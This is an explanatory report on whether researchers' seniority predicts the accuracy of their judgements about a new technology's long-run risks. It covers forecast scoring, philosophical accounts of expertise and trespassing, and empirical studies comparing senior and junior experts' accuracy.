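# Does Expert Seniority Predict Accuracy about a New Technology's Long-Run Risks?

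## The question and how accuracy is measured

Legislators, funders, voters and others who have to decide how dangerous a new technology could become usually rely on researchers who know it well. That is hard to do when the most eminent researchers in a field contradict each other. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned in September 2026 that AI could wipe out humanity as a by-product of some more innocent task (Ma, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, 2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize) with Hinton for the same line of work, said in an interview that he is not worried "at all" about that outcome (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026).

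Published estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe run from effectively zero to 99%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). A listener cannot check which expert is right, and has to act before the answer is known, if it ever is. Long-run risk questions, which concern serious harm from a technology over decades, usually put listeners in this position. Few outsiders can follow the technical arguments well enough to judge them, but they can see seniority, meaning a researcher's standing in the field as measured by academic rank, years of experience, citations or reputation among peers.

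### Three questions

Deciding whether to defer to senior researchers about risk involves three questions, and a study can answer one without answering the others.

1. Does seniority go with accuracy? That is, do the more senior people in a field make better judgements than their junior colleagues?
2. Does expertise in building a technology carry over to judging its risks?
3. How much weight should a listener give to any one opinion?

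Knowing how a device works may not carry over to forecasting its harms over fifty years, because those harms also depend on who buys it, what governments permit, and how quickly people notice and repair early damage. An engineer can know why a bridge is stiff without knowing how many lorries the council will allow on it in 2060. Similarly, knowing machine learning well doesn't guarantee knowing the literature on AI risk, or the reverse. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and measured the two kinds of knowledge separately, using a list of terms for each. The machine learning list included logistic regression and Markov random fields. The AI risk list included instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable AI system reason to pursue the same few intermediate goals, such as its own survival.

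Even if senior researchers turn out to be somewhat more accurate, a listener still has to decide how much weight to give one professor's estimate of 20% when forty other opinions are already available. That depends on how much more accurate the professor is and whether the professor knows something the other forty people don't. Ten researchers who trained in the same laboratory and read the same papers may provide little more information than one of them would.

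### Measures of seniority

Academic rank records the decision of a hiring or promotion committee. It is coarse, since full professors aged 45 and 70 have the same rank, and someone who has spent a career in a company may have no rank at all. Years of experience are easy to count, but they accumulate regardless of what a person does in them. Citation counts measure how often other papers refer to a person's work. The total never goes down, so a researcher who left a subject twenty years ago keeps the citations from it, and a single popular method can bring a researcher more citations than a dozen careful papers on that method's side effects.

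Peer reputation is harder to measure. Researchers can ask people in a field to name their best colleagues, or use prizes as a proxy. Either method can pick up qualities that a count misses, though scientists mostly esteem their colleagues for discoveries and seldom for forecasts. Fame is standing with the public, and it depends partly on achievement and partly on a willingness to talk to journalists and say something striking.

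These measures can rank the same person differently, even in ordinary cases. A 34-year-old who devised a method that everyone uses has many citations but few years of experience and perhaps a junior post. A physicist who moves into biosecurity at 50 has either thirty years of experience or none, depending on which field one counts. A pioneer, meaning a researcher whose early work founded a technology or made it practical, may rank at the top on every measure yet have done little recent work on the systems now in use. So a study that finds no benefit from years of experience does not show that peer reputation is uninformative, and the reverse is also true. Hinton and LeCun both won the Turing Award, so that measure of peer reputation cannot help anyone choose between them.

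Studies also set different thresholds for who counts as an expert. Field sent the survey to people with at least a year of postgraduate experience in a machine learning role or at least one accepted paper. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field, according to *Expert Political judgment*, an online summary of Tetlock's 2005 book. Both groups are domain experts, people who have trained and worked in the subject of the question. But many people in Field's pool could be early in their careers, so a result about domain experts may not apply to senior ones.

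### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A prediction can be scored for accuracy when it puts a probability on an event and describes the event precisely enough that everyone will later agree on whether it happened. A researcher's statement that a technology "could be catastrophic" can't be scored, because no outcome could prove it wrong. Once it is known whether the event happened, the question is called a resolved question.

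Forecasters can be good in two ways. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them occurs. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can have perfect calibration and hardly any discrimination, a type that *Expert Political Judgment* calls the "fence sitter".

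The Brier score combines the two. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event does not happen and (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes.

To see how the parts interact, imagine a town where it rains on 60% of days in the winter half of the year and never in the summer half, which averages to 30% of days overall.

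- A fence sitter who says 30% every day has perfect calibration, no discrimination, and an average score of 0.21.
- A forecaster who says 60% in winter and 0% in summer keeps the calibration, adds discrimination, and scores 0.12.
- A third forecaster separates the seasons just as widely but says 90% in winter and 30% in summer. That overstatement costs as much as the discrimination gained, and the score is back at 0.21.

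An average Brier score alone would not tell a reader whether a group of experts lacked insight or merely overstated their probabilities.

The score also rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is *q* and a person forecasts *f*, the expected score is (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term comes from the event's unpredictability, so it is the same for everyone. The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when *f* equals *q*. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) use the first term alone in *ForecastBench-Sim* and call it the excess Brier score.

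Comparing people's accuracy takes some care even on everyday questions. Users of open forecasting websites pick their own questions and can score well by picking easy ones. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) corrects for this by standardising each score, subtracting the average score of everyone who answered the same question and dividing by the spread of those scores. Gambling is harder to correct for. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who faces an even presidential election, assumes one winner, and bases every other political forecast on that assumption. The forecaster has an even chance of either doing brilliantly or getting the whole set wrong. People remember the successes, so a reputation for foresight that rests on one bold prediction is weak evidence of skill.

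### Why long-run risk forecasts can hardly be scored

When events are rare, there is often too little data for the Brier score to work well. To illustrate with this reference's own example, suppose that each disaster in a large set has a true chance of 5%. One forecaster always gives 5% and another always gives 1%. That fivefold difference is large for policy.

When a disaster does not happen, the forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001 and the one who said 5% scores 0.0025, so the mistaken forecaster comes out ahead by 0.0024. When a disaster does happen, the scores are 0.9801 and 0.9025, and the correct forecaster is ahead by 0.0776. Weighted by how often each case arises, the correct forecaster's expected advantage is

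0.05 × 0.0776 − 0.95 × 0.0024 = 0.0016 per question,

which is also (0.01 − 0.05)², as the formula above requires. From one question to the next, however, the difference between the two scores varies with a standard deviation of 0.08 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.0174. That is eleven times the advantage. Over *n* independent questions the standard error of the average difference is 0.0174/√*n*, and for the advantage to reach two standard errors *n* has to be about 475.

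Short records are misleading here because they favour the wrong forecaster. Which of the two gets the better Brier score depends only on whether more or less than 3% of the disasters occur. The forecaster who says 1% gets the better score 95% of the time on a single question, about 60% over ten questions, 36% over twenty and 2% over 475. Even with 475 questions, the observed gap between their scores will be smaller than two standard errors in about half of all trials. A study would need about 960 questions to have an 80% chance of finding a gap that large.

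This calculation assumes that the questions are independent, which is optimistic because disasters from one technology share causes. If the questions came in groups of five, and all five in a group always had the same outcome, a study would need 475 groups, or 2,375 questions, each taking decades to resolve.

A different scoring rule helps somewhat. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers an event with a true chance of one in ten and two forecasts of it, zero and one in four. The Brier score rates zero as the better forecast, but most people would say that calling the event impossible was the worse mistake. Jewson attributes this to people intuitively comparing probabilities by their ratio, while the Brier score uses their difference. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, fits the intuition better because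 a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the event occurs. For the forecasters who say 5% and 1%, the same two-standard-error calculation with logarithmic scores gives about 300 questions. That is fewer than the Brier score requires, but nobody has 300 independent resolved questions about technological catastrophe.

Fields with more data work this out in advance. For checking weather forecasts, Bradley and colleagues (2008) derived an exact expression for how much the score varies by chance, in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score*. For earthquakes, *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends checking, before looking at the observations, whether the expected amount of data could distinguish two forecasts. Its worked example uses a true probability of 0.001 and between 2,000 and 20,000 bins, each with one yes-or-no outcome.

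Lee and colleagues got around the shortage by using simulated cities. They paused 15 cities at two points each, then ran every paused city forward 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of runs in which an event occurred gave its probability almost directly. Of 3,000 questions, 940 concerned events that happened in at most 5% of runs. Nobody can rerun the twentieth century this way to check whether a physicist's 5% for nuclear war was a good estimate.

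One also cannot simply score the long-run questions that have already closed. Paleka and colleagues found the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a set of questions that had all resolved by January 2024. A question like that can close early only if the event happens. Someone who collected every closed question about disasters before 2100 would find that all of the disasters had occurred, and would conclude that the gloomiest forecasters were the most accurate. Human extinction has the opposite problem, because nobody would be left to record that it had happened.

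One substitute is reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters on how well they predict another group's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament on existential risk that asked for such predictions because it would be so long before the forecasts themselves could be scored. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports encouraging results from a randomized experiment, in which reciprocal scoring produced slightly less accurate answers than scoring against real outcomes, but the difference was not significant. However, that experiment also included superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts, who were scored against real outcomes. Without a group scored that way, reciprocal scoring rewards agreement, and a whole field that shares an error will look accurate.

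### Indirect evidence

All the evidence on whether seniority predicts accuracy about long-run risks is therefore indirect. Some of it consists of arguments for expecting that eminent researchers foresee more than others, or that their position distorts their judgment. Some comes from comparing how accurately people of different seniority answer questions that resolve soon enough to score. Forecasting tournaments have domain experts and superforecasters answer the same questions. These comparisons and tournaments measure accuracy properly, but mostly on events that are neither rare nor distant, and Lee and colleagues caution that good calibration on questions in general does not translate well to rare events.

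Old forecasts checked ten or more years later come closer to the time span in question, if the forecasters recorded definite predictions. Publication records can help show whether expertise carries over to an adjacent field, meaning one that shares some concepts or methods with a researcher's own but has its own literature and questions. Surveys can show whether senior and junior researchers disagree about risk, but not who is right.

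Case histories follow individual pioneers who warned about their technology or offered reassurance. They are the only evidence about the kind of person the listener is wondering about, but they are also the easiest evidence to select badly. A historian who starts from known disasters and looks for people who foresaw them will find some. Lee and colleagues note the statistical version of this mistake, which is that scoring forecasts only when the extreme event happened makes the people who exaggerated its chances look best.

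## Arguments for and against trusting eminent researchers on risk

To make the arguments concrete, suppose a chemist invents a compound that stops grease from soaking through paper. Fifteen years later, manufacturers put it in most takeaway boxes, and a health ministry wants to know whether it will make people ill over the next forty years. The chemist, a famous full professor with 30,000 citations, has an opinion on this question.

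### The case for deference

An eminent chemist advising a ministry on a new compound can tell it which of the compound's bonds are strong, whether sunlight or stomach acid will break it apart, and what the fragments would be. These facts rule out some harms, since a compound that falls apart in water within a day cannot build up in rivers for decades. Someone who does not know the chemistry might worry about the wrong danger.

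Eminent researchers learn about new findings early. They review manuscripts for journals, hear from former students about odd results, and have their own records of failed batches that they never published. With a new technology, this can put them a year or more ahead of anyone who relies on publications, though they lose that lead if they stop working on the subject.

Another argument for trusting eminent researchers is that they got through decades of examinations, hiring committees and peer review, while most of the people who started out with them did not. If this process selects for a general ability to reason from evidence, some of that ability should help them on unfamiliar questions too. But it may also select for stamina, or for luck in choosing a problem that turned out to be soluble.

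### Warnings against the speaker's own interest

Another argument applies only when a founder warns. A chemist who says her own compound is dangerous risks her reputation and her patents, which people seldom do without a reason. This argument builds on a point the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) makes in *Experts*, that when two people contradict each other and only one has a motive to lie, that person loses credibility. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. (Companies may also pay mainly for studies of drugs that already look promising, so bias need not explain the whole gap.) Given these figures, an unfavourable result from a company's study of its own drug deserves notice.

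Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose the ministry starts by giving the compound a 10% chance of being dangerous. A neutral toxicologist would warn 80% of the time if it is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is safe. The inventor is slower to warn, and would do so 30% of the time if it is dangerous and 2% of the time if it is safe. Bayes' rule then gives these results (own calculation):

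| Speaker | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral toxicologist | 31% | 3% |
| Inventor | 63% | 7% |

The inventor's warning should greatly raise the ministry's estimate of the danger, because she is 15 times as likely to give it if the compound is dangerous as if it is safe, but her reassurance should barely lower that estimate. By the same reasoning, Hinton's warning about AI is stronger evidence than LeCun's reassurance, other things being equal.

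An inventor close to retirement has less to lose by giving a warning. A warning can also bring attention and flatter the inventor, because it implies that the invention is powerful. If one inventor in ten would warn whatever the facts, the likelihood ratio falls from 15 to about 3, and a warning raises the ministry's estimate of the risk only to 26%, less than the toxicologist's warning does. So the argument depends on how much the inventor had to lose by speaking.

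### The case against deference

The chemist's work gives her little practice at judging risk, because the harms she is asked about take decades to appear. She has also spent twenty years on this family of compounds, and her students' careers depend on it. Goldman points out that interests can distort sincere opinions as well as produce dishonest ones. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) mentions Martin Fleischmann, who co-founded the study of cold fusion, the supposed production of nuclear energy at room temperature. Hardly anyone knew as much about it as Fleischmann, and he went on believing in it after most scientists had given it up.

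An eminent researcher's knowledge may also be out of date. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, defines expertise relative to a field at a particular time. An expert must have enough of the field's evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence. By this definition, Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day but not on today's. A chemist who last worked on a compound in 2009 may still have the skill to interpret evidence about it but lack the newer evidence, even as her citations keep rising.

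Much of the ministry's question also falls outside chemistry. Whether people fall ill depends on how much of the compound gets into food and what it does in the liver, which toxicologists study. The rest depends on what restaurants, suppliers and regulators do. For other technologies, the largest unknown is deliberate misuse.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

Suppose now that a toxicologist contradicts the chemist. The official who has to choose knows neither subject and so can't use opinions of her own to decide between them. Goldman lists five sources of evidence for someone in this position:

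- the arguments that the two experts give;
- the agreement of other experts with one side or the other;
- other experts' appraisals of the two, including formal credentials;
- the two experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

The arguments are of limited help because many of the steps are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. The official can't check a claim about liver enzymes, but she may notice that the toxicologist answers every objection while the chemist leaves several unanswered. Goldman accepts this as a sign of greater expertise, though it can mislead, since a well-coached witness can look just as good.

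Forty chemists may sign a letter in support of their colleague. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show when such numbers add anything. Let *H* be the claim that the compound is safe, and suppose that expert X believes it. Expert Y's agreement is further evidence for *H* only if

P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is true) > P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is false).

If researcher Y would follow researcher X in signing a claim 80% of the time, whether or not the claim is true, Y's signature adds no evidence to X's, even though Y sometimes dissents. The same might be true of forty former students who trust their professor. A signatory who repeated the measurements would add evidence, because the results might have shown that the claim was false.

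Seniority partly reflects how other researchers judge someone. Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement, because established researchers certify people who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that the certifiers consider basic. A chemist's chair and prizes are therefore evidence that other chemists think well of her chemistry. They provide little evidence about her knowledge of toxicology, and if the whole field shares a bias, they reflect that bias too.

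Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Few people today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. A novice can therefore check a forecaster afterwards without becoming an astronomer. But nobody can check the chemist's forty-year claim in time, so the official has to check the chemist's shorter-term predictions instead, such as how fast the compound would leak out of the boxes.

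*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues against this approach and expresses doubt that novices can reliably reach a better justified judgement in such cases. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi sets a condition that comes before any choice between experts: an expert's judgement is evidence only if experts are significantly more likely than novices to be right. Nobody doubts that chemists meet this condition on chemistry, but somebody would have to show that they meet it on the health of a population in 2060.

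### How far expertise extends

Collins and Evans separate several kinds of expertise. A person with contributory expertise can add to the science of a field. Interactional expertise is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do that work, and sociologists who study a laboratory for years often acquire it. Referred expertise is experience of contributing to one science, applied to a related one. Their example is the manager of a large physics project, who cannot do every specialist's job but knows from experience what doing one involves.

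The chemist has contributory expertise in making the compound. If she has worked alongside toxicologists for years, she may also have interactional expertise in their field, enough to follow their disputes and ask good questions. Her referred expertise might make her a good chair for the ministry's review panel, since she knows how laboratory results go wrong. None of this qualifies her to settle the toxicity question herself. Collins and Evans go further and write that scientists, as scientists, have nothing special to offer on public decisions outside their specialism. That seems too strong for a neighbouring field, and it is hard to reconcile with their own account of referred expertise.

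They also draw experts from outside the professions. Radioactive fallout from Chernobyl contaminated hill farms in Cumbria, in northern England. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that local farmers knew a great deal about how sheep behave and how rainwater runs on those hills, which mattered for limiting the damage, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. For the compound, the people who run the coating machines may know more about exposure than anyone on the panel.

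According to Collins and Evans, people at some distance from a dispute are often more certain about it than the specialists involved, because they learn about it through summaries that leave out the doubts. A chemist who isn't a toxicologist is at that distance from a dispute about a compound's toxicity. She may well speak more confidently than the toxicologists do, and a listener could easily mistake her confidence for superior knowledge.

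Ballantyne calls it epistemic trespassing when experts pass judgement in a field where they lack expertise. The best-known trespasser in his article is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace activism. Pauling claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds, and kept claiming this after medical researchers had run trials and found no such benefit.

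Pauling's case is easy to spot. Ballantyne is more interested in hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from two or more fields, because experts answering them can trespass without noticing. The ministry's question is hybridized. Ballantyne argues that experts who realise they lack the other field's evidence or skills should lower their confidence unless they have a good defence. Ballantyne examines three defences that the chemist could try.

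1. *The other field has nothing relevant to add.* This fails, because toxicologists have tests for exactly this sort of harm.
2. *My own field's evidence settles the matter.* This could work if she can show that no measurable amount of the compound ever leaves the paper. Ballantyne expects such conclusive evidence to be rare where a debate is still going on.
3. *My skills carry over.* This is the defence that Ballantyne expects to hear most often, and the article tests it against psychological research.

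That research shows some transfer between similar tasks. In one experiment, boys shot at an underwater target. When experimenters changed its depth, the boys who had first learned how water bends light needed fewer shots than the others. In another study, historians and secondary school pupils tried to make sense of conflicting documents about a battle in the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, followed by other historians and then the pupils, which suggests that skill carried over to a neighbouring field, but only partly. People can also apply a skill where it doesn't work. When experimenters told children that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters answered with a number. A chemist who judges toxicity by looking for reactive groups in a molecule may be making a subtler version of the same mistake.

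Ballantyne proposes that experts work with specialists when they venture into another field. The chemist's opinion deserves more trust if a toxicologist who knows the evidence has checked it and found it sound.

Watson (2022), in *Epistemic neighbors*, replies to Ballantyne that experts have good reason to cross into other fields more often than he allows. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, agree that trespassers can often claim to have the relevant skills and evidence, but add that they also need a refined sense of how and to whom to defer. The chemist can probably read a toxicology paper, but she may not know which laboratories toxicologists no longer trust. *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021) objects that an account of the fault should also cover people who don't admit to trespassing. An inventor who believes that toxicity is just more chemistry would never feel the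 doubt that Ballantyne's principle calls for.

These replies are about when an expert may reasonably speak. Listeners mostly need to know how much less accurate experts are when they do, and that has to be measured.

### When experience builds sound intuition

Senior researchers often cite their experience to support their judgements about risk. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein worked out when doing so is justified. Kahneman was known for exposing faulty intuitions, and Klein for studying professionals whose intuitions were excellent. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

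Kahneman and Klein's "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009) treats skilled intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings back stored experience, which supplies the answer. Nurses in a neonatal unit, for example, could spot babies with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. This works only if the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and the person has had enough opportunity to learn them, which in practice means many cases with prompt, clear feedback.

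These conditions fit the record of different professions fairly well. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this mixed performance "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule. According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, a consensus has formed since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

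The chemist meets both conditions at the bench. She runs a reaction in the morning, sees the yield by evening, and has done this thousands of times. If she says that a synthesis "feels wrong", her students should probably listen. She has had no such practice at judging whether a compound is harmless. Suppose she has invented five compounds in her career and one compound in twenty is harmful. The chance that all five were harmless is 0.95⁵, or 77% (own calculation). She has therefore most likely never seen one of her compounds hurt anyone, even if she is a poor judge of danger. If harm takes twenty years to show, she also doesn't know yet whether her recent compounds are harmful.

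A separate problem is that some events are not regular enough to forecast. Kahneman and Klein say long-term forecasting of political events fails for this reason, because history is too complex. They ask the reader to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Some risks from technology depend on highly regular processes, such as how a compound decays in soil, while others depend on less predictable ones, such as how governments will respond to a scare in 2050.

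Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients on a ward would get typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he was giving them the disease. A correct warning, by contrast, can look wrong because people act on it. If the ministry bans the compound on the chemist's advice, nobody falls ill, and she looks like an alarmist.

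This argument is weaker against forecasts that experts calculate, because the two conditions concern intuition. Astronomers can forecast the eclipse of 2130 without feedback on that eclipse because they have tested the laws behind it on many others. Similarly, a chemist who derives the compound's lifetime in groundwater from measured reaction rates doesn't need forty years of practice at predicting such lifetimes. The official should therefore ask her whether an estimate comes from calculation or intuition. How confident she sounds is a poor guide, since Kahneman and Klein report that confidence and accuracy are not consistently related.

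### Why correlations among professionals look weak

Studies often measure the value of expertise by a correlation. A study of professionals can find a weak correlation between their standing and their accuracy even if expertise is valuable, because correlations shrink when everyone studied is already similar on the trait in question. This effect is called range restriction. Height matters a good deal in basketball, for example, but it explains much less about who scores most among players who are all close to two metres tall.

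Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, give the standard formula. Let *r* be the correlation in the full population, and let *u* be the spread (standard deviation) of the trait in the group studied, divided by its spread in the full population. The correlation within the group is then

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)).

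With *r* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.3, the numerator is 0.15 and the denominator is √0.7725, or about 0.88, so *r*′ is about 0.17. The correlation has fallen by about two thirds, although the trait is as valuable as before.

Real data follow much the same pattern. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics text, uses the scores of people who took two American college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. The correlation between the tests is 0.66 for everyone. Among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, the spread of SAT scores is 0.51 times that of the full group, and the correlation is 0.43, close to the 0.41 the formula predicts.

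The shrinkage makes studies of experts hard to run. A researcher needs about 30 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, but about 270 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.17 (own calculation). Few studies can recruit that many senior scientists.

Defenders of experts can overuse the range restriction argument. Range restriction doesn't explain a weak correlation if expertise and accuracy are unrelated in the full population, and anyone who is free to guess *u*, the ratio of the spread in expertise among those selected to the spread in the full population, can inflate a weak result. An observed correlation of 0.05 becomes 0.16 if *u* is 0.3, but stays near 0.05 if *u* is close to 1. The correction formula also assumes a linear relation and direct selection on the trait. Universities select on publications and references, which are only correlated with expertise,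 and Hunter and colleagues show that the usual correction is too small when selection is indirect. They estimate that earlier analyses therefore understated the correlation between mental ability and job performance by about 25%.

The relevant correlation between expertise and accuracy depends on whom a listener is choosing between. If expertise and accuracy are both normally distributed, a correlation of 0.5 among the general public means that the more expert of two randomly chosen people is also the more accurate 67% of the time. Among professionals, where the correlation is 0.17, the figure is 55% (own calculation). The ministry would be right to consult a professor before a member of the public, but would gain very little by choosing the more eminent of two professors.

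### What each argument predicts

The arguments differ in what they lead one to expect from data.

| Argument | What the data should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Selection for ability | Senior researchers beat junior ones even on questions outside their specialism |
| Knowledge of the mechanism | Domain experts beat able outsiders, most clearly where physics or chemistry decides the outcome |
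| Early access to results | Active researchers have an advantage on near-term questions, and it shrinks as the horizon lengthens |
| Testimony against interest | Founders' warnings about their own work come true more often than other people's warnings |
| Commitment to a programme | Researchers rate the risks of their own programme lower than equally informed colleagues do |
| Out-of-date knowledge | Accuracy falls with the years since a person last worked on the subject, whatever the citation count |
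| Trespassing | Accuracy drops when the question moves to an adjacent field, and confidence drops less |
| Lack of feedback | Experience helps on frequent short-run forecasts and does not help on rare, distant events |

A near-zero correlation between seniority and accuracy among professionals would be ambiguous. Professionals could lack the feedback they need to learn from experience, or the sample could cover too narrow a range of expertise to show a correlation (range restriction). Asking professionals and lay people the same questions would help separate these explanations. Range restriction is plausible if the professionals do much better than the lay people, but not if they do no better.

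## Tests on questions with known answers

The simplest way to test whether senior people judge better than their junior colleagues is to give both groups the same questions and score the answers. Researchers have done this, or something close to it, with life scientists, economists, intelligence analysts and cancer biologists. They seldom measured seniority the same way, so disagreements between studies may come from the measure rather than the field.

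### Peer ratings of life scientists

For *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 experts from fields such as medicine, epidemiology, veterinary science and ecology. Each group mixed relative novices with people who had decades of experience. Participants briefly described their training and careers, in some workshops for only about a minute each. They then privately rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to answer questions on the workshop's topic. The study measured each person's status as the average rating they received from the others.

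The experts next answered five to ten factual questions, whose answers the researchers had taken from unpublished experimental results, regulatory databases and similar sources. For each question, they gave the lowest and highest values they considered realistic, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two limits. They then saw everyone's answers, discussed them in most cases, and answered again in private. To score the best guesses, Burgman and colleagues put all the answers to a question on a common scale and took the logarithm of the ratio between each guess and the true answer. Using the logarithm keeps one very inaccurate guess from dominating a person's average.

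In every workshop, people gave higher ratings to colleagues with more years in the field, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84. Ratings were less consistently related to publications and qualifications. People also rated themselves much as others rated them (the overall correlation was 0.85), so everyone in a workshop ranked the group in roughly the same way. That ranking was little help in predicting who would get the answers right. In the table, a negative correlation means that people with higher ratings made smaller errors.

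| Workshop topic | People | Questions | Rating and error, before discussion | Rating and error, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 10 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 10 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 8 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | 5 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | 6 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
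| Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of the twelve correlations was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that people cannot identify the accurate members of a group by status, and can find them only by testing everyone.

However, the workshops were too small for the lack of significance to be strong evidence of no correlation. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, and the risk analysis group's correlation fell just short of that. Most of the correlations also favoured high-status experts, four of the six before discussion and five afterwards.

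Pooling the workshops makes better use of the data. The usual method converts each correlation *r* to Fisher's *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)], whose sampling variance is close to 1/(*n* − 3) whatever the true correlation. It then averages the *z* values with weights of *n* − 3 and converts the average back to a correlation. For the second round, this gives about −0.18, with a 95% interval from about −0.36 to 0.01 (own calculation). The first round gives −0.19.

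If the true figure is −0.18, the higher-rated of two randomly chosen participants is the more accurate about 56% of the time. At the end of the interval most favourable to status, that rises to 62% (own calculation). Status was therefore a poor guide to accuracy, though the data don't rule out a small advantage for higher-rated participants. Range restriction does little to explain the weak correlation, since experience in most workshops ran from none to about 40 years. Measurement noise is a better explanation, because five to ten questions measure anyone's accuracy only roughly, and noise in the scores pulls correlations towards zero. If half the variation in scores were noise, a true correlation of −0.25 would show up as −0.18.

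Discussion improved average accuracy in all six workshops. In the frog ecology group, several of the most experienced people became much more accurate after they clarified the questions and heard other opinions, which is why the correlation there changed from 0.19 to −0.47. Perhaps experienced people benefit more from good discussion, though with 13 participants the change could easily be due to chance.

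Burgman and colleagues also report that the group's average answer did about as well as the highest-rated person, or better, in nearly every workshop. The comparison is a little unfair to that person because it uses their answers from before the discussion but the group's average from after it. Part of the group's lead therefore comes from the discussion.

### Academic rank and citations

A larger test measured seniority by academic rank and citations. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, the economists DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academics, mostly behavioural economists and psychologists, to forecast the results of an experiment that had already taken place. Nearly 10,000 online workers had alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. Their incentives differed. Some earned a few cents per 100 points, some earned money for the Red Cross,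 and some only learned that many earlier participants had scored above 2,000.

The forecasters saw the average scores for three of these treatments: 1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with one cent per 100 points, and 2,175 with ten cents. They then predicted the averages for the other 15 and could win a cash prize that depended on their accuracy.

Senior academics were no more accurate than junior ones. In the 2017 version of the paper, DellaVigna and Pope report that full professors' errors were 16 points larger than assistant professors', compared with an average error of 169 points. The 95% interval for this difference runs from 1 point smaller to 33 points larger (own calculation), so any advantage for full professors was probably very small. Associate professors' errors were 24 points larger than assistant professors'. The least-cited academics had the smallest errors.

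That last result differs between versions of the paper. In their 2016 draft, DellaVigna and Pope wrote that more citations went with lower accuracy. By 2017 they reported no significant differences by rank or citations once the analysis included both along with the academics' fields, and they write in the published abstract that rank and citations "do not correlate with accuracy". The safest reading is that seniority made no difference to accuracy.

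DellaVigna and Pope checked whether the professors had rushed the survey. They found that senior academics had not answered faster or less carefully than others, and controlling for effort left the estimates almost unchanged. Academics who had written a paper on the psychology behind a particular treatment forecast it no better than they forecast the other treatments, and the data rule out a benefit of more than about 5% of the average error. Experience with the same online workforce in their own research also made no difference to accuracy.

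In DellaVigna and Pope's study, the 15 most-cited academics did slightly worse than the others, and PhD students did as well as the academics. The academics had predicted that the most-cited would do better than the rest and that PhD students would do worse.

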